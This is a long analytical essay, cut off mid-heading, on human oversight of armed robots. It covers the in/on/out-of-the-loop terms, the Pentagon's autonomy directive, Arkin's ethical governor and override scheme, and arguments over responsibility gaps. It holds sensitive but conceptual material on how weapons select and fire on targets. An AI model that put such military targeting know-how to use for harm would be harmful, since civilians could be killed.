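# Human oversight of armed robots: who is responsible, and how outside review can be overridden

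## How an armed robot fires, and where a person can step in

An armed robot is a weapon that can carry out some part of an attack by itself. A simple example is a missile that steers to its target after launch. Others are a ship's gun that tracks and shoots down whatever is flying at the ship, and a drone that circles over an area until its sensor finds something to hit. Armed forces have used all three kinds for decades. When critics ask who is responsible for what such a weapon does, officials usually say that a person is. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military AI, opens with his statement (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

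Three terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a human supervisor watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no person able or expected to step in.

### One attack, step by step

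An engagement is one attack on one target or group of targets, from selection to effect. The full process, including the search before the engagement and the check after it, has six steps: detect an object, identify it, select it for attack, authorise the use of force, fire, and assess the result.

The Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, keeps a human in the loop. The gunner finds a vehicle in the sight, judges that it is an enemy tank, locks the missile onto it and pulls the trigger. The missile then steers itself, and the gunner cannot call it back.

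The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its radar detects fast objects closing on the ship, its computer compares their speed and course with those of a threat, and the gun fires without a human command. A supervisor at a console has a few seconds to order it to hold fire. By 2015, at least thirty countries had defensive weapons with a similar supervised mode.

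The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that is also the warhead), operates with the human out of the loop. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The Harpy circles there until its sensor detects a type of radar signal stored in its memory, then dives on the source.

| Step | Javelin (in the loop) | Phalanx in automatic mode (on the loop) | Harpy (out of the loop) |
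|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Gunner | Radar | Onboard sensor |
| Identify | Gunner | Computer, from speed and course | Computer, from the radar signal |
| Select | Gunner, by locking on | Computer | Computer |
| Authorise | Gunner, under orders | Crew, in advance, by switching on the mode | Commander, in advance, by ordering the launch |
| Fire | Gunner; the missile then steers itself | Computer, unless the supervisor stops it | Computer |
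| Assess | Gunner | Radar and computer, with the supervisor watching | People, later and by other means |

In every column a person authorises the use of force, but what that person knows at the time differs. The Javelin gunner is looking at the tank. The Phalanx crew approves in advance any attack on whatever meets the computer's criteria while the mode is on. The commander who launches a Harpy agrees to destroy a radar that perhaps nobody has found yet.

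Software now does much of the work that comes before a weapon is fired. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a demonstration in which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used a system called Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. According to internal documents obtained by Bloomberg and reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in designating targets. When a soldier fires a missile at a target from the software's list, there is still a human in the loop, but that person may contribute little to the decision. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on recommendations from a system that the commander did not build or review and cannot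 fully audit.

### What the Pentagon's definitions cover

The United States is the best documented case. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original 2012 version, sorts weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype that lets operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on them.

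How a weapon is classified therefore depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. The directive's glossary counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a general class such as one model of tank. By that definition, a Harpy crew has not selected a target, because "radars of this type in this area" is a class. Homing missiles that find their target only after launch count as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. Their classification therefore depends partly on how people use them and on probability.

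Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, tests the definition with a hard case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones might then search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation. Tan finds that the directive doesn't make clear whether a person would still have selected those targets, and thinks the search arguably breaks the link to the human judgment behind the original order.

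None of the directive's definitions uses the word "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons a human "on the loop", and other autonomous weapons a human "out of the loop". The primer still quotes the 2012 wording, "a human operator", where the current text has "an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" but that its new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the two versions mean the same. The directive does not cover mines, although no person decides when a mine goes off.

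The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The directive instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. According to Tan, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was vague on purpose because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. Yet in June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the directive does keep a human "in the loop". Perhaps the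 official meant only that some person always decides to use the weapon, which is also true of the Harpy.

According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that picks targets and directs force, as well as the weapon.

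### The same words for different weapons

Sources use these labels differently. *Warfare* (2026), a reference-book entry on autonomous weapons, uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop. Its example is a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has selected, which under the Pentagon's scheme has a human in the loop. The same entry classes the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as out-of-the-loop, on the ground that people are much less able than the machines to monitor and react. Under the directive, a Phalanx with a supervisor at the console is operator-supervised, regardless of how quickly the supervisor can react.

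Elsewhere, "in the loop" covers far more than pulling a trigger. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes US nuclear policy, which forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This covers the people who prepare the information as well as those who carry out the order. The paper also cites the legal scholar Brian Cox on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers. The Phalanx is an example. Its crew can move the person from on the loop to in it by setting the gun to wait for a firing command, without changing the hardware. The label thus describes a weapon in a particular mode under particular orders, so a manufacturer's assurance that a product "keeps a human in the loop" is little guide to how a unit under attack will set it.

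### Needed for the attack, or only able to correct it

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose dropping the spatial picture and asking what the person causes. They write about AI systems in general, but note that the loop vocabulary has an especially long history in the debate on weapons. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override it. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

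One way to apply the test is to ask what the weapon does if the operator can't respond, for example because the enemy has jammed the radio link or the operator has fainted. A weapon that needs approval does not fire, while a weapon under supervision fires anyway. The two screens might still look almost alike, with a button to approve on one and a countdown and a button to cancel on the other. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation lists these designs as neighbouring levels, five and six, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority, but they see a difference in kind. *Warfare*, by contrast, calls the difference between on and out of the loop one of degree. Both can be right, because they are describing different boundaries. A weapon either waits for approval or doesn't, but the time a supervisor has to intervene can shrink by fractions of a second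 until there is none.

A weapon that needs a person's approval cannot fire without it, even when approval has become routine, but the requirement does not make that person careful. Baum and Laux grant that someone who clicks "approve" every time without thinking provides no real oversight. A supervisor who can veto attacks may do better if they are prepared and have time to act. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, threatens both kinds of oversight. A supervisor who watches and rightly does not intervene has no effect on that attack, but is still doing the job because they would have vetoed a bad one.

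An override is a person's power to reverse the machine's decision, either by stopping an attack or by ordering one the machine has refused. Baum and Laux argue that a supervisor who intervenes becomes necessary for the particular outcome that follows. Someone who orders a refused attack is therefore as much a cause of it as a Javelin gunner is of a Javelin strike.

People can also intervene earlier or later. Baum and Laux distinguish three roles: setting limits before the system runs, watching it in real time, and reviewing the logs afterwards to change how it will behave in future. Their civilian example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for the driver to correct but whose sensitivity someone can adjust beforehand. Similarly, a Harpy's commander cannot affect the dive but can choose the area and the list of radars before launch, and can narrow both for the next launch if this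 one goes wrong.

Often one person must both approve attacks and watch for the system's faults. Baum and Laux see this as a conflict of roles, because someone who takes part in the process lacks distance from it. Their main remedy is a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

### Three meanings of responsibility

"The operator is responsible" can mean three things. The first is that the operator has a duty before and during the attack. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (the military's orders on when its forces may shoot).

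Or it can mean that the operator must explain the attack afterwards to someone entitled to ask, and it matters who that is. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian commander in a coalition answers to Australian law and the Australian people, whatever targeting standard an ally applies. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, as summarised by Small Wars Journal (2026), also holds that commanders at every level "remain personally accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, not wrongful attacks.

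The third meaning is liability to punishment or payment. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind, and a machine has none. According to *Warfare*, the person who chose to activate the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but it may seem unfair to blame that person if the weapon then does something unpredictable. In Tan's example of the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the law could hold the commander who approved the original target responsible for an unlawful strike by the swarm.

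A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. If a Phalanx in automatic mode shot down a civilian aircraft, the supervisor, who had a duty to watch, might have to explain to a board of inquiry why no order to hold fire came. If the supervisor had only four seconds to give that order, a court might well find no crime, and the government might pay the families without conceding that anyone was at fault. The Pentagon official whom NOTUS quoted placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command (the line of authority from the head of government through commanders to the operator), not with the software. That settles who has the duty, but not who will question them or whether anyone can be punished.

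### The rings of review

Other people check the weapon before and after it is used, and the programme that builds it is the most closely involved. Under Directive 3000.09, the military service that wants the weapon designs and tests it, trains its operators and arranges a legal review.

Outside that ring, other offices of the same government review weapons. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether major systems have passed realistic trials, and the department's General Counsel helps review their legality. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement. A working group advises those officials, and all its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel. These offices' scrutiny counts as external review because they did not build the weapon, but they ultimately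 report to the same Secretary of Defense as the people who did.

Legislatures, courts and international bodies can provide oversight from outside the department. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and any waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026) reported that the congressional watchdog had found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. Courts get involved later, when someone brings a prosecution or a claim. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations weapons convention since 2014, but the forum works by consensus, so one state can hold up the rest.

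Suppliers differ from other overseers because their power comes from a contract. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Pentagon's policy is now to ask vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the June memorandum, as summarized by Small Wars Journal, contracts must also prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval.

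## The view that a person with an override makes someone answerable

Officials who hold people responsible for supervised weapons have to explain how anyone answers for a shot that the machine selected and fired. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave an unusually detailed answer in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and a 2009 book with a similar title. Both describe software that would keep an armed robot within the law of war and make named people accept responsibility for using it. Arkin's team built parts of the software in a mission-planning and simulation program, not on an armed robot. The security writer Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quoted the 2007 report's warning that these first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

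### A robot that can withhold fire

At the centre of the design is the ethical governor, a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the gun. Arkin took the name from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor works from two lists of rules. Prohibitions come mostly from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking cultural property. Obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement and set out which targets the robot must attack. If F₁ to Fₙ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ the obligations, the robot has permission to fire only when

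(not F₁ and not F₂ … and not Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ … or Oₘ).

So a single prohibition blocks the attack, and the absence of any prohibition is not enough to allow it. Before applying these rules, the robot must identify the target with a certainty above a threshold set before the mission. The governor then searches for the weapon and firing position that should do the least damage to bystanders and their property. If even that damage is too great for the target's military value, the robot does not fire.

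The design is stricter than the law of war, which permits many attacks that no mission requires. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that this strictness helps assign responsibility, because every shot must rest on an explicit obligation that one person wrote and another agreed to use. They add that nobody needs to invoke self-defence for a robot, a common excuse when soldiers kill civilians, because its designers can program it to put civilian lives above its own survival.

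All of this depends on the sensors. Arkin's team assumed that machines would eventually tell combatants from civilians accurately enough, and the governor can't protect a farmer whom the robot has already classified as a fighter.

### Signing for the mission

In a second program, the responsibility adviser, the operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, which the program checks against a database. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. The screen shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, and the operator ticks a box for each. It then shows news stories about similar cases with the relevant law, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

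Arkin and colleagues also place "great responsibility" on whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code. They would bar civilians from operating the robot, since only military personnel have the legal authority to conduct lethal operations. They also rule out any learning during a mission, so that the robot applies the rules the operator accepted. This restriction is meant to close the responsibility gap that the philosopher Andreas Matthias had predicted for machines that learn, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm.

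There is little evidence that the adviser works. A member of the research team played an untrained user in two scenarios. One re-enacted an incident reported in 2006, in which US forces held back from bombing Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The adviser correctly showed an obligation to fire on the fighters and a prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other scenario drew on footage of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb and then received an order to kill the one who was still alive. The adviser displayed the user's obligations towards prisoners. The software showed the right texts in both scenarios, but the team left it to later experiments to test whether reading them makes people obey the law any better.

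As with clicking through a software licence, typing a name shows who agreed to the terms, but not that the person understood them or, in an army, was free to decline them.

### Who may overrule the robot

Others had already proposed looser arrangements. In "command by negation", which the military writer John Klein described in 2003, a person monitors an unmanned aircraft's attacks and can override them. Arkin also lets the operator override the robot, either to stop an attack (a negative override) or to insist on one that the robot will not make (a positive override). In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Arkin compared the negative override to "a big red button" marked "don't shoot".

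The design deliberately makes it easier to stop an attack than to order one that the governor has refused. One operator can stop an attack from the console at once, without reading any explanation. Ordering the robot to fire against the governor's refusal takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, who each send a separate coded authorisation. The operator must first read and tick off every rule the attack appears to break. The system then notifies higher authorities, and if the override sets aside the law of war, it also sends a record to military lawyers and to "International Authorities". *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists accountability practices such as incident reports, investigations and military discipline, but none that automatically notifies outsiders in this way.

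Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the positive override, because the robot could then err only by not firing. They keep it as an option because the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the rules of war and carry the guilt. They think that if anyone does this, it must be a person.

An imagined sentry robot guards a fuel depot at night. It has a gun, a camera and a heat sensor, and its orders cover a strip of ground between the depot and an outer fence. It selects and fires on armed intruders there by itself, while a supervisor in a cabin watches the camera feed and can override it.

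| Governor | Supervisor | Result | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Agrees | No shot | If the intruder was an attacker who then blew up the depot: whoever wrote and coded the rules, and the commander who relied on the robot |
| Refuses | Overrules, with a superior | The robot fires | The two people who gave the order |
| Permits | Agrees, by not intervening | The robot fires | The operator who accepted the mission and the commander who approved it; also the writers and coders of the rules, if the rules were wrong |
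| Permits | Overrules | No shot | The supervisor, for the attack that did not happen |

Arkin and colleagues are most definite about who is responsible when people order a robot to fire after it has refused. They say the robot then becomes an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode it "must accept all responsibility". In other cases, their answer depends on what each person accepted or wrote earlier.

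Most shots from a supervised weapon will fall in the third row, where the machine permits the attack and the supervisor does nothing. The log would contain a name typed before the mission, but nothing in the design records what the supervisor saw on the screen or thought about it. The operator and commander are responsible for such a shot because they agreed in advance to attacks of that type, not because someone could have used the override.

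The scheme also carries an engineering risk. It combines the governor's setting and the override by "exclusive or", so the gun can fire when exactly one of them is on. Suppose the supervisor switches on the override to stop a permitted attack, and the intruder then surrenders, so the governor's permission switches off. Only the override is now on, and by the formula the gun can fire. Elsewhere in the paper, the operator sets the permission directly to "false", which avoids the problem, and the two-person rule should catch it as well. But a real weapon would need separate commands for "stop" and "fire", not one switch that reverses the governor's setting.

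### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US government reaches a similar conclusion without Arkin's software. Its white paper for the UN talks in Geneva, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), explains that Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" levels of judgment because no single level suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. The paper argues that less human involvement is sometimes better, as with the Phalanx and the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, which hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand.

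The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment". Giving up control can also serve a person's intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control once the danger has passed, and few pilots would complain that this usurped their judgment.

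On this account, a person can make the judgment that counts before the weapon selects a target. A commander might confine an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters compound where everything is a lawful target, much as an artillery officer shells an area. Or they might send a weapon that reacts only to radio frequencies that civilian equipment generally does not emit. Either way, a person has decided when, where and against what to use force, and the machine carries out that decision.

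That earlier judgment can become outdated. If a ceasefire comes into effect after a commander has authorised an attack, the United States would class a strike on the authorised target as an "unintended engagement". For this reason the directive requires weapons to complete an attack within the time the commander intended and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, within the intended area. A weapon that can't do so must break off or ask an operator for further input. The depot commander's approval should therefore cover a stated strip of ground for a stated number of hours, since approval "until further notice" would be hard to defend.

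The phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and Tan describes the right level as a calculation of risk that depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways it might fail. That is sensible advice for a commander, but it makes an investigator's job harder, because an officer accused of exercising too little judgment can reply that no minimum existed. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to be more specific. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's draft of the annual defence bill keeps the phrase but adds that people must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Weapons would need a means for the operator to intervene, monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. An investigator could learn much more about a shot that nobody stopped from these records than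 from Arkin's logs, though they would still show how the machine chose its target and not the supervisor's reasons.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

Defenders of supervised weapons have a strong precedent, because soldiers have long used weapons that find their own targets and cannot be recalled. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) points to homing missiles, which have long been in service without anyone requiring the missile to make legal judgments. The 2018 white paper adds the HARM, a missile that homes in on radars, and the SMArt 155, an artillery shell whose sensors look for targets of a programmed type. The gun crew that fires a SMArt 155 does not choose the individual vehicle and cannot stop the shell, yet no one concludes that this frees the crew and their commander from responsibility. A supervisor who can intervene has more power over the attack than they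 do, so it would be odd if adding a stop button removed responsibility.

Arkin and colleagues use the same reply against Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who argued that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for an autonomous robot's war crime. They point out that land mines, cruise missiles and the Phalanx already use lethal force autonomously to some degree, and that most people do not consider such weapons unethical. Critics do condemn anti-personnel mines, but their objection is that the mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, not that nobody is responsible for laying them.

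The precedent shows that responsibility does not require the power to recall a weapon, but it is less helpful for robots that operate for long periods in changing places. An artillery officer knows roughly where a shell will land and how soon. A robot that patrols a town for a day will meet people and situations that its commander never considered, and the commander's earlier decision covers them only loosely. The US government concedes part of this in its 2020 commentaries. It says that a commander who relies on a machine to identify targets must consider how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other information is available and how urgent the decision is. The commander must also take feasible precautions, which may include monitoring the weapon while it operates.

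Those commentaries hold designers, developers, procurement officials, commanders and operators each responsible for their own decisions under the law of war, and using a machine excuses none of them. But the United States had also stated in 2017 that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war, even when civilians die, and that decision-makers must be judged on the information they had at the time. In the depot example, the robot has passed its tests, the crew are trained and the commander has chosen the area with care, but a sensor fails and the robot kills a mechanic. Under these two positions, everyone can account for their decisions and no one has broken the law of war. The United States sees no "accountability gap" in the use of such weapons. That is right about the decisions, but the mechanic's family might reasonably see a gap because no one answers for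 the death.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set a harder test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the campaigners' standard of meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand and be able to direct each use of force, and ask what kind of control would justify holding someone responsible. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person can press a button when a light comes on without knowing what the button does. Causing the outcome is not enough either if the person misunderstands what the machine can do. They propose two necessary conditions.

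The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that the relevant people have for acting or holding back, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what would happen if the facts were different. For example, the system should register whether or not there are children at the target, and its behaviour should change accordingly. A system can score well in trials and still fail this test. The two philosophers cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

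The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can be traced back to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for choosing to drink while knowing they still had to drive home. Similarly, a pilot who is permitted to override an aircraft's collision-avoidance system ought to find out before take-off whether the controls will allow it. If the pilot did check, but an engineer had concealed a defect, responsibility passes to the engineer.

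Neither condition requires a person to pull the trigger. Some legal scholars insist on a human decision close in time to each attack, while Mark Roorda argues that NATO's ordinary targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under sufficient control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders know enough. They quote former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in the particular place where it would be used, whether the enemy could hack it and whether the staff could switch it off immediately.

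An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a village has meaningful control over it and is plainly guilty.

### The sentry robot under both conditions

The reasons the depot robot must track are to stop armed attackers and to spare everyone else. One can test whether it does so with a child who climbs the fence holding a stick, an attacker who drops the rifle and raises both hands, and a friendly patrol that takes a short cut across the strip. If the robot fires at any warm, person-sized shape with something long in its hand, it will do well against attackers in trials but shoot the child, because it has learned the wrong cue, as the wolf classifier did.

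Besides training a better classifier, the army has two other remedies. It could change the surroundings with a higher fence, lights and warning signs, so that a child hardly ever gets in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest the same approach for self-driving cars, which could have their own lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. The army could also rely on the supervisor. Tracking applies to the people and the machine together, so a supervisor who recognises the child and uses the override to stop the gun makes up for what the robot lacks, provided there is time to act.

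An override contributes much less to tracing. Suppose the engineer who designed the robot knows that it cannot recognise surrender, but considers this the commander's responsibility. The commander fully accepts responsibility for the robot but, after only a short briefing, believes that it can recognise surrender. The supervisor has orders to watch for technical faults. The robot then shoots a man who has his hands up. The stop button worked, but nobody had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this split between programmers and commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap.

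The commander at the depot needed to know what the robot's sensors could not recognise. One sentence in the briefing might have explained this, but a quicker override button would not have helped. Arkin's design therefore contributes more to tracing through its sign-in procedure than through its override. However, the prototype's screens list what the robot must and must not attack, rather than what its sensors cannot recognise.

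### From "could have stopped it" to "is responsible for it"

People who defend supervised weapons often infer that the supervisor is responsible because the supervisor has the power to stop the weapon. As it stands, this reasoning applies to too many people. An electrician could have cut the power to the sentry robot, and a clerk walking past the console could have hit the button, but neither is responsible for the shooting, because neither had the job of watching the robot. The reasoning also excludes the commander who placed the robot at the fence, who was asleep and could not have stopped that shot but has more to answer for than the clerk.

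A sounder version adds that the supervisor had a duty to watch, knew or should have known that the attack was wrong, and had a working control and enough time to use it. If all of that is true, the conclusion follows. A supervisor who recognises a child on the screen, has ten seconds to intervene and does nothing is to blame for the death. A supervisor who lacks the knowledge or the time may still owe an explanation, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that an attempt to punish them may fail in court as well as being unfair.

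*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case in which a person did answer for a mistake. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to place the enemy in one spot, and Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He concludes that people should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, though software that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped. He also concludes that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude.

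The episode supports the defenders in one respect. Human judgment did not prevent the error, but it left someone who could explain what the evidence was and why it had seemed good enough. However, Ramos had given an order, whereas a supervisor who lets a machine's attack go ahead has not, and may have nothing to report except that the picture looked normal.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) suggest a better basis for answerability than the stop button. They write about AI agents in general, not weapons. They argue that whoever sets an agent's limits must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. It still allows us to ask whether things went wrong in the limits themselves, in their translation into software, in the machine's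 failure to keep to them, or in the inspection of its earlier work.

At the depot, this account makes the commander answerable first, because the commander chose the strip of ground, the hours and the types of target. The supervisor is answerable for the watching. This is the best basis I have found for the view that supervised weapons keep people responsible, but it supports only a weaker version of that view, since a duty to explain oneself is neither guilt nor compensation. It also applies only to people who had a real chance to take precautions. A supervisor who came on shift with every setting already fixed had hardly any chance, and one who is blamed anyway becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

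## The view that the supervisor gets the blame without the control

Critics of supervised weapons and many of their defenders agree that people are responsible only for what they can control. The critics argue that a supervisor controls very little of what an armed robot does. If the critics are right, either nobody is responsible for a wrongful shot or the supervisor unfairly takes the blame. Philosophers have mostly written about the first possibility, while accident researchers have written more about operators who are blamed for other people's failures.

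### Machines that nobody can fully predict

Matthias (2004) made this argument about machines in general in *The responsibility gap*. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose how to act based on them. Some machines keep learning after they leave the factory, so some of their behavior comes from experience that no person selected. Nobody has enough control over some of what these machines do to be responsible for it.

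One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was, and uses these records to steer. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth never told it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover's decision rested on pictures it took after landing. Normally an operating manual settles such disputes by listing what the machine will do, and whoever switches the machine on accepts responsibility for that. But nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that changes in use. Its errors are not always defects either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

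Matthias considered human supervision as a remedy but thought it often impossible, because the machine may have information that the person lacks or may work too fast. A footnote discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Similarly, a navy that buys a gun because it reacts faster than the crew would not need it if the crew could check every shot in time.

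Weapon designers can avoid part of the problem by adopting Arkin's ban on learning during a mission, which would keep the depot robot's behaviour fixed. However, Matthias also points out that people have to use tests to infer what a neural network has learned, because they can't read it directly. The commander of a robot with a fixed network knows how it did in trials, but not how it will act in a situation the trials left out. The size of the gap then depends on how closely the trials resembled the place where the robot is used, which an army can influence.

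### Programmer, commander or machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) turned the gap into an argument against using such weapons at all:

1. A just war requires that, for the deaths it causes, there is someone whom others can fairly hold responsible.
2. When a weapon really chooses its own targets, nobody can fairly hold its programmers, its commander or the machine responsible for the people it kills.
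3. It is therefore wrong to use that weapon in war.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them and nobody answers for the decision, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to find a responsible person.

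Sparrow supports the second premise by imagining an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried for the bombing.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but if they told the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army took on that risk. And if the aircraft learns from experience, it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

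Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable. But he thinks autonomy must mean something more than unreliability, because armies buy smart weapons expecting them to hit the right targets more often than dumb ones. It means that the commander's orders influence what the machine does without determining it. The more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to punish the commander for the machine's choice.

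Holding the machine responsible would require a way to punish it. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that these would be punishments only if the machine suffered in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet that condition. One that did would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

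Sparrow considers the child soldier the closest human parallel to an armed robot. Child soldiers are independent enough that their commander does not fully control their actions, but too young to bear responsibility for them. Sparrow expects robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He regards existing autonomous weapons, which would include the Phalanx, as similar to other long-range weapons that may go astray. He also concedes that requiring a person to approve each attack avoids the problem for now, although he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up and enemies jam radio links. His fighter pilot example is closer to the supervisor's position. A pilot may make the final decision to fire but rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold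 the pilot responsible if the computer is wrong.

### The decision to send it

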